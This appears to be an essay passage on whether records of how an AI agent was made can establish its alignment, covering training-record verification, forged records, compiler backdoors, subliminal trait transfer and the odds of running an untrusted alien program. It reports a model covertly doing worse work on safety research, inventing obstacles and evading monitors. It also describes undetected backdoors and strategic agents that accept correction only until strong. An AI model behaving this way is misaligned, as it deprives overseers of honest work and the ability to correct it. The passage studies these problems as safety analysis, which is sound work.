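This still doesn't prove that DES had no trap door, because an agency with a secret way into the cipher would have wanted it to resist everybody else's attacks too. De Meyer and Vaudenay point out that none of Coppersmith's criteria addresses linear cryptanalysis, another powerful attack, and that only one of the eight tables meets the limit they set for resisting it. They also call the way the tables were generated a mystery, though their own method shows how someone could have done it with the computers of the 1970s. The key was also short enough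 for someone with a large budget to try every possible key, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed in 1998 with a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. We can be confident that the designers wanted DES to withstand differential cryptanalysis, but it is less clear that everyone involved wanted it to be unbreakable.

### When an object is good evidence

People could learn much more about purpose from the DES tables than from the Dual EC constants, for reasons that also apply outside cryptography. One is that the tables took effort to make. Filling them with random numbers would have been easier, and De Meyer and Vaudenay found that two sets of replacement tables later proposed by other researchers each broke a different one of IBM's criteria. A designer who didn't care about differential cryptanalysis would have had no reason to make that effort. In Dual EC,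 it was about equally easy to make *Q* honestly or dishonestly.

The effort was also useless for the most obvious rival purpose, making a weak cipher look strong. Customers in 1977 had not heard of the attack, so protection against it could not have impressed them. Careful work that customers won't notice is better evidence of a maker's standards than work done for show.

Finally, Biham and Shamir discovered the attack independently, years after IBM had published the tables. If IBM alone had explained the regularities, a sceptic could have replied that IBM had invented a respectable purpose to fit them. Sober asks for independent knowledge of what the designer wanted. Here people knew independently what anyone who wanted a strong cipher would have to do, which is nearly as good.

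It is hard to infer the makers' purpose from an unlabelled AI model, because nobody chose its weights one at a time. Suppose its users find that it gives careful medical advice even in a language with only a few thousand speakers, where hardly anyone would have tested it. The makers may have worked to get this right, or training on English may have produced the same care in other languages without any extra work. In the second case, the careful advice is not evidence that the makers made an effort for speakers of that language.

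We could look for ways the received program helps us that the senders never mentioned. Suppose that after we have run it for fifty years, our own biologists discover that a common type of molecule harms the grandchildren of people who take it. We then find that the program's old drug designs always avoided that type of molecule, even when this made the drug harder to produce. Senders who only wanted a quick welcome would have had no reason to take such care, but those who wanted healthy hosts for centuries would, just as a farmer has his own reasons to vaccinate his cattle.

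A better sign would be something that selfish senders would dislike, such as code that prevents the program from being copied to other planets. Turchin guessed that we would be as likely to hear from a civilisation taken over by a self-spreading program as from a healthy one. If 10% of healthy civilisations included a working limit on copying and 0.1% of the others did, finding one would raise the probability that the senders were healthy from 50% to 99%. We would have to understand the code well enough to know that the limit worked and that no secret signal could remove it. We would also have to ask why the senders wanted a limit, since they may have thought the program was dangerous.

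## What a record of the making can establish

Investigators learned the history of the Dual EC constants from emails, leaked memos and a payment, which they could not have found by studying the constants. The sceptic's fourth premise is that an unknown intelligence comes with no independent evidence of that kind. This is probably true of the received program, because everything we have came from the senders. We could check their story only if we found another source of evidence about them, such as a second civilisation that had dealt with them.

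Premise 4 may not be true of the unlabelled model. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so somebody rented out the chips, somebody supplied the electricity, and somebody probably paid people to write or grade example answers. Any of them may have kept invoices, and a former employee may decide to talk. Because the premise describes only what we know about a particular agent so far, testimony from one honest witness could make it false.

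If we had an agent's complete and accurate design history, how much closer would we be to knowing that it is aligned?

### Safety from the ground up

Some people think an agent's history is nearly all that matters, because makers who do not build safety in from the start cannot add it later. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this view in 2013, when he and Luke Muehlhauser, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), met several people who doubted their strategy. In the transcript (MIRI, 2014), Yudkowsky says he never had much hope of approaching a project that was about to finish a dangerous AI and giving it results that would make the AI safe. The project would need to have worked with that concern "from the ground up". He knew of no technique for turning a powerful mind made of arbitrary parts into a friendly one. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software.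 Its engineers need guarantees about what the system will do, so they choose a different architecture from the one they would use if they only wanted something that worked.

Jacob Steinhardt disagreed. He thought that the more safety research people do, the later in a project they can apply it. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, asked why something like a vision module should have to be designed with safety in mind. Yudkowsky conceded a good deal. He did not mind how a component found mathematical proofs, as long as something else checked them and the component was not itself a hostile superintelligence. He worried much more about components that choose actions, and most about those that let a system modify itself, where one mistake could permanently change its purpose. His main point was that builders who start with a safe architecture will find places in it where they can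 use whatever works, but if they start with whatever works, they probably can't add a safe architecture later.

If Yudkowsky is right, people who receive a finished agent can't repair it if its makers neglected safety, so they have a strong reason to check its history for neglect. The history matters less if Steinhardt is right, because recipients who know enough could make up for some of the neglect themselves.

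Today's developers first train a model to predict text and then train it to be helpful, which is roughly the order Yudkowsky was gloomy about. The results have been better than a reader of the 2013 conversation might have expected, at least while the models have had little power. In his view, though, even a perfect record of such training would not be very reassuring, because this is the wrong way to build a mind. The kind of record he wanted would include the makers' reasons for expecting each part to be safe, much as an engineer who writes a program to be verifiable can explain why it works.

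### Watching the construction

Makers can write a false history, so the safest record may be one that the recipients make by watching the construction. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) considered how two AIs that do not trust each other could cooperate. They could build a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then give it everything they own. Each would only have to check the new AI during its construction, which Dai thought would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

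Tim Freeman, whom Dai later quoted, proposed a way for one AI to use such a construction to prove what its own code is. Suppose agent *A* wants to convince agent *B* that it runs the program *S*:

1. *A* agrees to let a new machine, *A′*, replace it.
2. *A* and *B* monitor the manufacture of *A′* together, and both see that it will run *S*.
3. *A* hands over all its resources to *A′* and shuts down.

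The proposal is clever because *B* never has to inspect *A*. Whatever *A* was running is gone, and *B* saw how its replacement was made.

Inspecting an existing machine is harder, according to participants in the online discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code?* One contributor suggests that an agent could keep logs for others to audit, but notes that these would show that it was running certain code and could not prove that it was running nothing else. To address this, the auditor might ask the agent to use up its spare computing power on hard puzzles. Someone replies that the agent may have found a faster way to do its official work, and so still have power to spare. Building a successor in a neutral place, where both parties can watch, avoids much of this. Even then, a sceptic in the discussion worries that *A* may not really shut down, or may build another agent without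 the witnesses to *A′*'s construction knowing.

With the received program, we would already know what code was running, because we would have built the computer and loaded the code ourselves. We would learn nothing new about it from Freeman's proof. But we can apply his idea at an earlier stage. Suppose that instead of a finished program, the senders transmitted a large set of training data and instructions for training an AI on it. We would do the training ourselves, with our own witnesses watching every step. We would then know the agent's design history from the start of training, although we still wouldn't know why the senders had chosen those data.

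On Earth, rival governments could agree to monitor each other's training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals in which a training run goes ahead only if all the required parties have signed it cryptographically. In another design, a second processor in a sealed enclosure beside the AI chip records the chip's work. If anyone breaks in, the device erases its secrets and may permanently blow its own fuses. Both schemes must be in place before training starts, so neither can help people who have just downloaded the unlabelled model. If the model's makers later produced a record, the users would have to find out whether it was genuine.

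### Catching a forged training record

A forger who has the finished weights can invent a record of how they were trained. The crudest forgery is to claim that training began with weights identical to the finished ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a subtler one, in which the "training" code copies the finished weights from a file labelled as data instead of training a model. A verifier who ran this code would get exactly the right model. Forgers can also invent data that pushes the weights in whatever direction they like.

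Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a protocol that makes such forgeries much harder. It relies on a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any file into a short number, in such a way that nobody knows how to find two different files with the same number. The protocol works like this:

1. Before training, the makers hash every piece of data, then hash all the results together with a random number of their choice. This gives a number called the seed.
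2. A public procedure uses the seed to generate the random starting weights and to shuffle the data into the order in which the model will see them.
3. During training, the makers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals.
4. Afterwards, they give the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier recomputes the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the order are correct.
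5. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint has just learned the data that it should have, and repeats the training between a few suspicious checkpoints to see if the results match.

The seed stops forgers from steering the weights with made-up data. If they change one letter of one document, they get a new seed, new starting weights and a new order, so they can't work out in advance which data would push the weights where they want them. (The designers of Dual EC could have derived *Q* from a hash for the same reason, if they had wanted to show that nobody had the key.)

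Step 5 takes advantage of the way models remember. For a piece of data *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues define

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average error on texts kept out of training − error on *d*

A high *M* means the model does better on *d* than on similar texts it has never seen. Choi and colleagues found that *M* rises sharply just after the model trains on *d* and then slowly falls. At the ninth checkpoint, *M* should therefore be highest for the ninth batch of data and still somewhat raised for the eighth.

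They tested this on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, and on other models with up to a billion weights, where the pattern was clearer. When they joined the first half of one training run to the second half of another, the model's memory of earlier batches stopped abruptly at the join. When they blended real checkpoints to make fake ones, the pattern vanished. These tests used 1% of the data and added about 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

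Undeclared data are harder to catch, because the verifier can't test the model's memory of texts that nobody has handed over. In one trial, the researchers added undeclared computer code amounting to 5% of a batch. The weights moved suspiciously far during that batch, and when the verifier repeated the training without the code, the results didn't match. But someone who added a modest amount of data to only a few batches would probably go undetected. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't spot inserted backdoors or small direct edits to the weights. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training material during training, so nobody can fix the order of the data beforehand.

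These gaps matter here because makers with a secret aim might need only a small backdoor, and because developers use reinforcement learning to shape much of how a modern assistant behaves.

The makers also have to compute the seed before they train. If they don't, they can still hand over their files, but the verifier loses the protection the seed gives. Testing the finished model can't make up for this. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), such tests can't reliably confirm or refute that a particular text was in the training data.

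### Signatures and proofs

A signed statement is the easiest kind of record to produce. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that makers list their data, training scripts, software, settings, type of chip, and start and end times, sign the list, and attach it to a hash of the model file. People who download the model can hash their own copy and check that the list refers to that file. This would partly address a problem that *Safety cases we can check together* complains about, that outsiders can't confirm whether the system an inspector examined is the one a company released. It would not help people who use a model over the internet, because they don't have the file.

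A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement may still be false. Human signatures have value partly because a company that signs a lie risks being sued, but a civilisation in another galaxy would not face that risk.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) adds a way to check whether a given text was part of the training. The trainer produces a chain of records that can only be added to, and a verifier with the training data can check the text against it. This can confirm, for example, that a model which did well in an exam had not seen the questions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a more ambitious scheme called ZkAudit. The makers commit to a data set and a set of weights, and prove that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask questions that nobody had thought of at the time, and the data can remain secret.

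Schemes like ZkAudit use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private data. Unlike the tests by Choi and colleagues, they don't depend on spotting suspicious patterns, but they require a lot of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports proving times for LoRA, a popular method of extra training that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and adjusts a small added set. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving a single step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving 10,000 steps at three minutes each would take three weeks, which would be practical for a company. But if the same factor applied to the whole training of a large model, a three-month run would take about 250 years to prove on the same equipment.

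One way to save time is to prove less, as *zkLLMPoT* (2026) does. According to Xia and colleagues, it proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the computation needed doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the operations the system covers took 131 seconds for a passage of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The benchmarks used made-up numbers arranged in the dimensions of real models. The proof is closer to a test result than to a history of the model, since it shows how well the model does on some inputs, however it was made.

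Even a valid proof of every training step would not show why the makers chose the data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that people can honestly train a model on data they designed to corrupt it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that records from secure chips might one day show that a model was trained in a particular way to follow a published set of principles, but calls how to do this an open problem. It adds that verifying training methods will become more useful if researchers learn how a model's safety depends on them. At present, we could have a perfect record of the method without knowing what sort of agent it tends to produce.

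### Clean source code, corrupted program

A record of the ingredients can also be true and leave out the tools. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how much this can matter in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was the compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the machine code computers run. Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version has to be compiled by an earlier one. Thompson described the following trick:

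1. He adds a few lines to the compiler's source code. Whenever the compiler translates the program that checks passwords, these lines make it insert a secret password that will always work.
2. He adds some more lines. Whenever the compiler translates a compiler, these make it insert both sets of lines into the result.
3. He compiles this source code once, installs the resulting compiler, and deletes all the added lines from the source.

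Every piece of source code on the system is now clean, and an auditor could read all of it and find nothing wrong. But the installed compiler still inserts the secret password, and if the auditor recompiles the compiler from its clean source, the installed compiler puts both tricks into the new copy. The source code accurately records what the programmers wrote, except for the malicious code that was in the compiler's source for one afternoon and then removed. In 2009 a virus called Induc spread in a related way, by infecting the programming tool Delphi so that programs built with it also carried the virus.

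David Wheeler worked out a remedy, which he set out in his 2009 doctoral thesis, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. It requires a second compiler, *T*, that other people wrote independently. Call the suspect compiler *A* and its source code *s*. After confirming that *A* reproduces itself exactly when it compiles *s*, the auditor does the following:

1. She compiles *s* with *T*, which gives a new compiler, *X*. Its machine code looks different from *A*'s, because *T* translates in its own way, but it should behave just as an honest *A* would.
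2. She compiles *s* again, this time with *X*, which gives *Y*.
3. She compares *Y* with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* is a faithful translation of *s*, then *A* and *Y* both result from translating *s* with a compiler that behaves as *s* describes, so they must be identical. If *A* contains Thompson's trick, *Y* won't, and the two will differ. *T* need not be trustworthy in general, because the method fails only if *T* contains something that corrupts this particular compiler in the same way. That is unlikely if the people who wrote *T* had no connection with those who wrote *A*. Wheeler tried the method on a deliberately corrupted compiler and found the difference.

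This shows that a program matches its source code, but it would not catch a backdoor written openly in the source. Many software projects now aim for the same kind of match through reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source with the specified tools gets an identical file. This practice assumes that people can audit and reproduce the relationship between source and program, and Hatta (2026) argues that AI models break that assumption. To rebuild a model, people would need its code, data, settings, software tools and hardware configuration, each of which may be hard to obtain for legal, technical or economic reasons.

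Even people who had all of these would probably not get an identical file. Choi and colleagues note that unavoidable hardware noise prevents two training runs from ending in exactly the same weights. A second laboratory that repeated the training of the unlabelled model could only check whether its result was close to the original, and it could mistake a small edit to the weights for the effect of noise.

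If the senders supplied a compiler along with their source code, we could still apply Wheeler's idea to the received program by writing a second compiler ourselves. We would then know that the program did what its source code described, but we would still have to understand the source.

### A love of owls

Unlike source code, training data can mislead people who read it, because they may not be able to see what a model will learn from it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues give an example in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and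 more than 60% of the time afterwards.

In another experiment, the model that wrote the numbers was misaligned. Earlier training on insecure computer code had made it prone to recommending things like violence. The researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, and trained a normal copy on the rest. The copy gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on numbers from harmless models.

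A short calculation helps to explain how this could happen. Suppose that the teacher, which produces the data, began with the same weights as the student and that a small change Δ_T has since been made to them. Let the matrix *J* record how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ_T. If the student takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, its weights change by

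Δ_S = *η* *J*ᵀ(*J*Δ_T)

where *η* sets the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved towards the teacher, we multiply the two changes together:

Δ_S · Δ_T = *η* ‖*J*Δ_T‖²

The calculation shows that when a student model starts with the teacher's weights and takes one small training step on the teacher's outputs, it never moves away from the teacher. Unless their outputs were already the same, it moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, whether the outputs are about owls or numbers. The calculation doesn't show which traits will carry over, but it fits another result, that traits generally did not pass between models that started from different weights.

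*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to the LoRA training method. It notes that researchers have also found the effect in two smaller open models, one from the Qwen family and one from Gemma. It also notes that Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments using extra training sold by OpenAI, which does not disclose how it carries out that training. If the effect depends on LoRA, models trained in other ways may be safe from it. But developers often use LoRA, and Xia and colleagues call training of this type the natural starting point for cryptographic proofs. A company could therefore prove that it had trained a model only on a certain list of numbers, publish the list, and still pass on a trait that no reader of the list would suspect.

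If the record had shown that the numbers came from a model instructed to love owls, a reader could have guessed what to look for. So a record of the training data should include where the data came from, and if another AI wrote them, we would want that AI's history too.

If the senders gave us a recipe instead of a finished program, their own AIs might well have produced the data. The experiments suggest that those AIs' hidden traits would probably not carry over if we generated our own starting weights instead of using any the senders supplied. The data could still teach bad lessons through its content, for instance through a million stories in which wise hosts give their computer whatever it asks for.

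### What the makers wanted and what they got

If the record were complete and traced every document to its origin, and the makers were sincere, it would settle what we have called design intent. We would still have to find out whether they succeeded in making the agent aligned with human interests.

In January 2026, Anthropic released an unusually detailed constitution for its Claude models, which explains how Claude should act and why, and which the company uses in training. It is much better evidence of the developer's intent than the two lines that came with the unlabelled model. It is specific enough for outsiders to notice when Claude departs from it, and for employees to object if the company secretly trained for something else. But Anthropic also uses the constitution to ask Claude to put a high priority on not undermining human oversight, on the grounds that current models may have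 mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Anthropic therefore acknowledges that it may not have made the model it intended.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that training had produced unwanted behaviour in its GPT-6 Astra model. According to *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, the model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the tasks described as safety research and 16% in the others. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour.

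OpenAI had trained the model, so it had a much fuller record than a stranger would, and it found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no gap. The drop was also associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Strangers with only the finished model could have measured the gap if they had thought to compare the two descriptions, but they couldn't have found out when it developed. Nobody could have learned about the gap by reading what the makers intended, even with the record.

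We can roughly estimate how much a record of honest intent should raise our confidence that an agent is aligned. In our earlier example, an agent that had passed every test had a 71% chance of being aligned and a 29% chance of being strategic. Suppose half of the strategic agents come from dishonest makers and half from honest makers whose training went wrong. For every five aligned agents, there is then one strategic agent from each group of makers. If a perfect record proves that the makers were honest, we can rule out the agents from dishonest makers, which raises the chance of alignment to five in six, or 83%. A record of intent can't raise it further, because honest makers whose training failed have just as good a record of intent as those whose training succeeded.

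To get past 83%, we would also need a record of the method and some experience of how well it works. If the same makers had trained fifty other agents in the same way, and people had relied on those agents for years without finding a strategic one, we would have grounds for thinking that honest failures were rare. Users of the unlabelled model might discover that it belongs to such a family. But experience with the other agents would cover only the situations those agents had faced.

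### Records from the senders

The senders could transmit a record of how they made the program, which might include their training data, their laboratory notebooks, and a hundred years of argument about what it means to help a stranger. But the record would come from the same people who wrote the note. Suppose 80% of honest senders would include such a record, and 60% of dishonest senders would forge one to make their story more convincing. If we initially thought there was a 50% chance that the senders were honest, receiving the record would raise that probability to only 57%.

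We could check some parts of the record without trusting the senders. If they sent the data, the code and the checkpoints, we could repeat stretches of the training on our own machines and compare the results. The same calculation gives the same answer wherever it is done, so we could become confident that these data, in this order, produce these weights. This would rule out many forgeries, including any in which the senders heavily edited the finished weights by hand.

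Even an accurate training record could mislead us, because we couldn't check whether the senders had left out other training runs. The protocol of Choi and colleagues lets the makers choose a 32-bit random number when they compute the seed, so that they can run honest experiments more than once. There are about 4.3 billion such numbers, and each leads to a different training run. A human company could afford to try only a few. A very rich civilisation might try millions, keep the one agent that happened to be helpful in tests and ruthless afterwards, and send us a completely accurate record of its training without mentioning the other runs.

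The senders' research notes might be more useful to us than their program. If the senders had worked out how to build an agent that serves whoever runs it, the notes would contain their reasons for thinking the method works, and we could check those reasons without trusting them, as we can with a mathematical proof. We could then leave their program switched off and use the method to build our own agent, with our own data and witnesses. We might not understand the notes well enough to do this, and clever senders could hide a mistake in a long argument. But we could look for mistakes for as long as we liked before running anything.

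## Whether later checks can replace a missing design history

If the senders included no research notes, and nobody ever found out who made the unlabelled model, people could check the agent only retrospectively, by watching it, looking inside it, and inferring its purpose from its features. The table compares these checks with a record of how the agent was made, for each claim someone might want to confirm.

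| Evidence | Built for us | Aligned now | Will stay aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | No. Kind and selfish makers could both produce an agent that behaves well | In part. It exposes careless agents and limits our estimate of misconduct in routine jobs | Only for conditions like those the agent has already met |
| Inspection | Rarely. It shows how the agent works, not why somebody made it that way | Yes in principle, but today's tools miss too much | In part. It may show whether the agent can change itself |
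| Inferred purpose | Sometimes, if a feature took effort and would have been useless to selfish makers | Weakly, because makers who mean well can fail | Hardly at all |
| Record of the making | Yes, if it is genuine and complete | Only with experience of how well the makers' method works | Only with long experience of similar agents |

### Where a check can rival a record

Inspection could in principle replace a missing design history as evidence of present alignment. A design record is only indirect evidence, because it shows what sort of agent the makers were likely to produce. If we could see what the agent was disposed to do, its history would add nothing on that point. A doctor who sees a fracture on an X-ray doesn't need to hear about the fall to know that the bone is broken.

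Inspection doesn't have to be perfect to match a record of good intentions. In our earlier example, proof that the makers were honest raised the probability of alignment from 71% to 83%, and a clean audit with a 59% detection rate raised it to 86%. With both, one strategic agent would remain for every five aligned ones, and the audit would miss it 41% of the time, so the probability would be

5 / (5 + 0.41) ≈ 92%

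if the inspection worked equally well whoever the makers were. That is still much too low for a power grid, and the 59% would probably fall for an agent whose secrets nobody had planted.

Inspection can't replace a design record if the danger depends on what somebody else knows. Some neural networks have weaknesses that only the holder of a secret key can exploit, and we can't tell from the network's file whether anyone holds the key. A design record might settle this if it showed that the makers had derived their random numbers by a public procedure that gave them no way to build in a key.

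The entry for inferring that the makers built the agent for us is also open to dispute. An object can be good evidence of its designers' purpose, as the tables in the DES cipher show. But most such evidence about the received program, such as a built-in limit on copying, depends on inspecting it.

The fact that the senders sent code at all is a clue that recipients can use without understanding the code. Hippke and Learned think that humans should never transmit code, because recipients can't assess the risk, and should instead send a plain-text encyclopedia, images and music in simple formats. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has considered the similar question of what we could leave for a civilisation that might evolve on Earth after we die out. According to the summary by Wiblin and Harris (2019) in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, he suggests that we could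 pass on lessons from history, neglected research questions, and social science that fosters peace, while leaving out engineering hints that would speed up the development of dangerous weapons. Readers could think about such a message before acting on it.

If considerate senders reason this way, a program is a bad sign. Suppose 20% of considerate senders would transmit a program, and 80% of senders who wanted to use us would. Receiving one would then quadruple the odds that the senders wanted to use us. Considerate senders might still have a good reason to choose a program, since an encyclopedia can't answer questions from readers its authors never imagined.

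A design history is least useful for judging whether an agent will stay aligned, because it ends when the agent leaves its makers. Recipients can start their own record at that point. They can compute a hash of the agent's file on the day it arrives and run only copies that match, so that nobody alters the agent without their knowledge. An unaltered agent may still act differently in new circumstances. It also can't learn much about us, and if we let it keep notes, its conduct may change while the file stays the same.

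We might also settle for confirming something weaker. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Christiano says he used to think an AI had to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He now thinks it may only need to respect our short-term preferences well enough that we stay informed and can correct it later. This would be easier to define than "human interests", so it might be easier to look for inside an agent. It would not be easier to confirm from behavior, because a strategic agent would also accept correction until it was strong enough to refuse.

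### Answers that need no trust

The safest answer to accept from an agent we don't trust is one that is hard to find but easy to check. If we ask the received program for the factors of 1,022,117 and it returns 1,009 and 1,013, we can check the answer by multiplying them. We can check a formal proof the same way on a larger scale, since an invalid step fails no matter who wrote it.

Our proof-checking software must read the proof without executing any part of it. Hippke and Learned point out that even TeX, which mathematicians use to typeset their papers, is a complete programming language, so a paper in that format could carry a virus. The proof should be in a language that can only state steps, and people should read the theorem themselves to check that it is the one they asked for.

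Under this policy, we give up most of what the senders promised, because theorems alone don't meet material needs such as food. Drugs are harder to check than proofs, but we can try them on a few volunteers and watch for the effects we know how to measure. The policy fails completely for the nanobot blueprint, which nobody understands. We could inspect the finished machines for as long as we liked, but the only real test would be to release them, and by then it would be too late to reject them.

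Turchin gives two more examples of answers that we couldn't check safely. In one, a message recommends quickly compressing 10 kilograms of plutonium as a new source of energy, and doing so causes a disaster for the whole planet. In the other, a message warns us never to experiment with a certain particle, because the experiment could blow up the Earth. The warning might save us, or the senders might want to keep us from developing some technology, and the obvious way to find out would be to do the experiment they warned against.

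Even a correct answer can do harm. A valid proof might reveal a fast way to break the ciphers that banks use, and we would wish we had not published it. We get some protection by choosing the questions ourselves and keeping the answers private until we have thought about their uses.

### Leaving the program switched off

We could also study how the agent works and build our own. This would take time, perhaps decades for an alien design, and a civilisation in a hurry might not be able to wait that long.

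The approach fails if nobody can follow the reasons behind the design. People would then be tempted to run the program and ask it to explain itself, which would mean relying on it again. They might instead train a new agent on the program's answers. But a model trained on another model's output can pick up its traits without anyone noticing, even when the output is only strings of numbers, at least when both models began with the same weights. The new agent might therefore be less independent than it looked.

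Users of the unlabelled model have the much easier option of using a different one. If a model from a known company does the job almost as well, they lose little by switching. They would still have to decide how far to trust the company, but they could examine its records and sue it.

### Small amounts of trust

People can also use an agent they haven't confirmed if they limit the damage it can do. If the company lets the unlabelled model make payments of up to £500 a day, and an accountant reviews them every week, the model can lose at most £3,500 before she sees what it has done. The company then only has to be sure that the model's work is worth that risk. But it has to pay the accountant, and it can't use the model for large payments.

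Limits that make sense for one company may not make sense for everybody. If 100,000 companies adopted the same arrangement and a hidden flaw showed up in every copy on the same day, they would lose £50 million in total, even though none had risked more than £500 that day.

Limits on the received program last only as long as people are willing to enforce them. Hippke and Learned ask whether it would be ethical to imprison a sentient being if it expressed incredible pain because of small errors in how we had built the box. The keepers would have no good way to tell whether the pain was real. If most voters wanted to free the program, a democratic government would have to defy them or give in. Keeping an agent in a box for centuries therefore requires many generations to continue disbelieving it or to confine it despite believing it.

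### Running it anyway

These precautions assume that we can manage without the program. Turchin considers what a civilisation should do if it probably can't. Suppose 99% of civilisations at our stage die out, so we have a 1% chance of surviving without help. We then receive a message containing a program that has a 50% chance of saving us and a 50% chance of killing us. Running it would raise our chance of survival from 1% to 50%.

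The reasoning is easy to generalise. Let *s* be the probability that we survive without the program, *a* the probability that the program saves us, and *k* the probability that it destroys us. If it does neither, we are back where we started and survive with probability *s*. Our chance of survival if we run it is then

*a* + (1 − *a* − *k*)*s*

which is greater than *s* when

*a* / *k* > *s* / (1 − *s*)

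So the gamble is worthwhile only if the odds that the program saves us rather than destroys us are better than the odds that we survive alone. In Turchin's case, these odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 99, so the gamble would be worthwhile even if the program were ninety times as likely to destroy us as to save us. If we had an 80% chance of surviving alone, the program's odds would have to be better than 4 to 1. A program at our earlier ceiling of 71% would not be good enough.

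The rule gives the level of confidence we need in the program, but not how much confidence is justified. Turchin assumes a 50% chance that the program is friendly, but we have no way to confirm that it is. His own reasoning about who sends messages shows how easily the figure could be wrong. He estimates that an infected civilisation sends ten million times as many signals as a healthy one. If there were a thousand infected civilisations for every ten million healthy ones, a message would have only about a 0.1% chance of coming from a healthy one. Even if every healthy civilisation's program would save us, running the message would then cut our chance of survival from 1% to about 0.1%.

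The other figure, our 1% chance of surviving alone, is just as uncertain. An earlier version of Turchin's paper, *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, says that running an alien AI may be reasonable if we expect to die out soon. But people frightened enough to expect that might judge its likelihood poorly, and a hostile sender would have good reason to encourage the belief. Turchin's list of baits includes a warning about an enemy civilisation, with an offer of protection.

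The calculation also counts only survival and extinction. Some outcomes could be worse than extinction, such as a program that kept billions of people alive in misery because it had a use for them. Let survival be worth 1 and extinction 0, and suppose that such an outcome would be a hundred times as bad as survival is good. If half a percentage point of the 50% chance of disaster were a chance of this outcome, running the program would be worth

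0.5 − 0.005 × 100 = 0

and we would do slightly better to take our 1% chance. Nobody knows what the right numbers are. The comparison could also go the other way, since whatever threatened us without the program might bring about something worse than extinction too.

### An AI that is friendly to somebody else

Christiano has a different argument for running the program, which doesn't require that the senders built it for us. James Miller and Turchin (2025), in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, apply it to a civilisation that expects to build an unfriendly superintelligence of its own. They argue that if the senders' AI is also misaligned, we are doomed either way, but if the senders aligned it, it may be our only way to avoid extinction.

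Here, "friendly" can mean friendly to the senders. The argument uses a veil of ignorance, in which you choose a rule before you know whether you will belong to the senders' civilisation or the recipients', with an equal chance of each. If the recipients refuse the program and their own AI destroys them, their planet goes to a machine whose goals neither civilisation wanted, whereas accepting an AI that serves the senders' values gives the planet to something at least one civilisation cares about. Since you might be one of the senders, you would prefer a rule that recipients should accept the program.

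Wei Dai, who proposed the jointly built AI discussed earlier, was sceptical of this argument, which has two weaknesses. It works only if we should care about an alien civilisation's values whatever they are. Someone who found those values worthless or horrible might see no reason to prefer the senders' AI to our own. The claim that we are doomed either way also depends on near certainty that we will fail to build a friendly AI ourselves. If we had a 30% chance of succeeding, we would lose that chance by running a hostile AI.

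The veil can also count against running the program. A hostile, self-copying program would use the Earth to send itself to other worlds, so its next victims also have a stake in our choice, and behind the veil you might be one of them. If each planet that ran the program infected ten others, running it for a 50% chance of rescuing one planet could easily do more harm than good overall.

A commenter in *Could a single alien message destroy us* gives a related reason for optimism. If we could commit ourselves to sending only friendly messages, we would know that many other civilisations had once been in our position and had made the same commitment. The commenter also suggests that even a message with a 10% chance of being unfriendly might be worth reading, because a friendly one could protect us from AI and other dangers. By our rule, a program with a 90% chance of saving us and a 10% chance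 of destroying us is worth running if our chance of survival without it is below 90%.

But our promise can't cause other civilisations to make one. At most, it is evidence about those that reason as we do. The civilisations that break the promise may also send nearly all the messages. If 99.9% kept it and Turchin's ratio were right, almost all the messages we received would still come from the 0.1% that broke it.

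Christiano (2018), in *Weird question*, offered a prize to anyone who could show whether we would have noticed a civilisation halfway across the observable universe that used a galaxy's resources to get our attention. Dai replied that if the aliens could turn matter entirely into energy, ordinary sky surveys should have found their beacon easily. Christiano came to think there were probably no unnoticed aliens worth looking for. That is a reason not to count on being rescued by aliens, but it doesn't help us decide what to do with a program that has already arrived.

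### Destroy it, hide it, wait or read it

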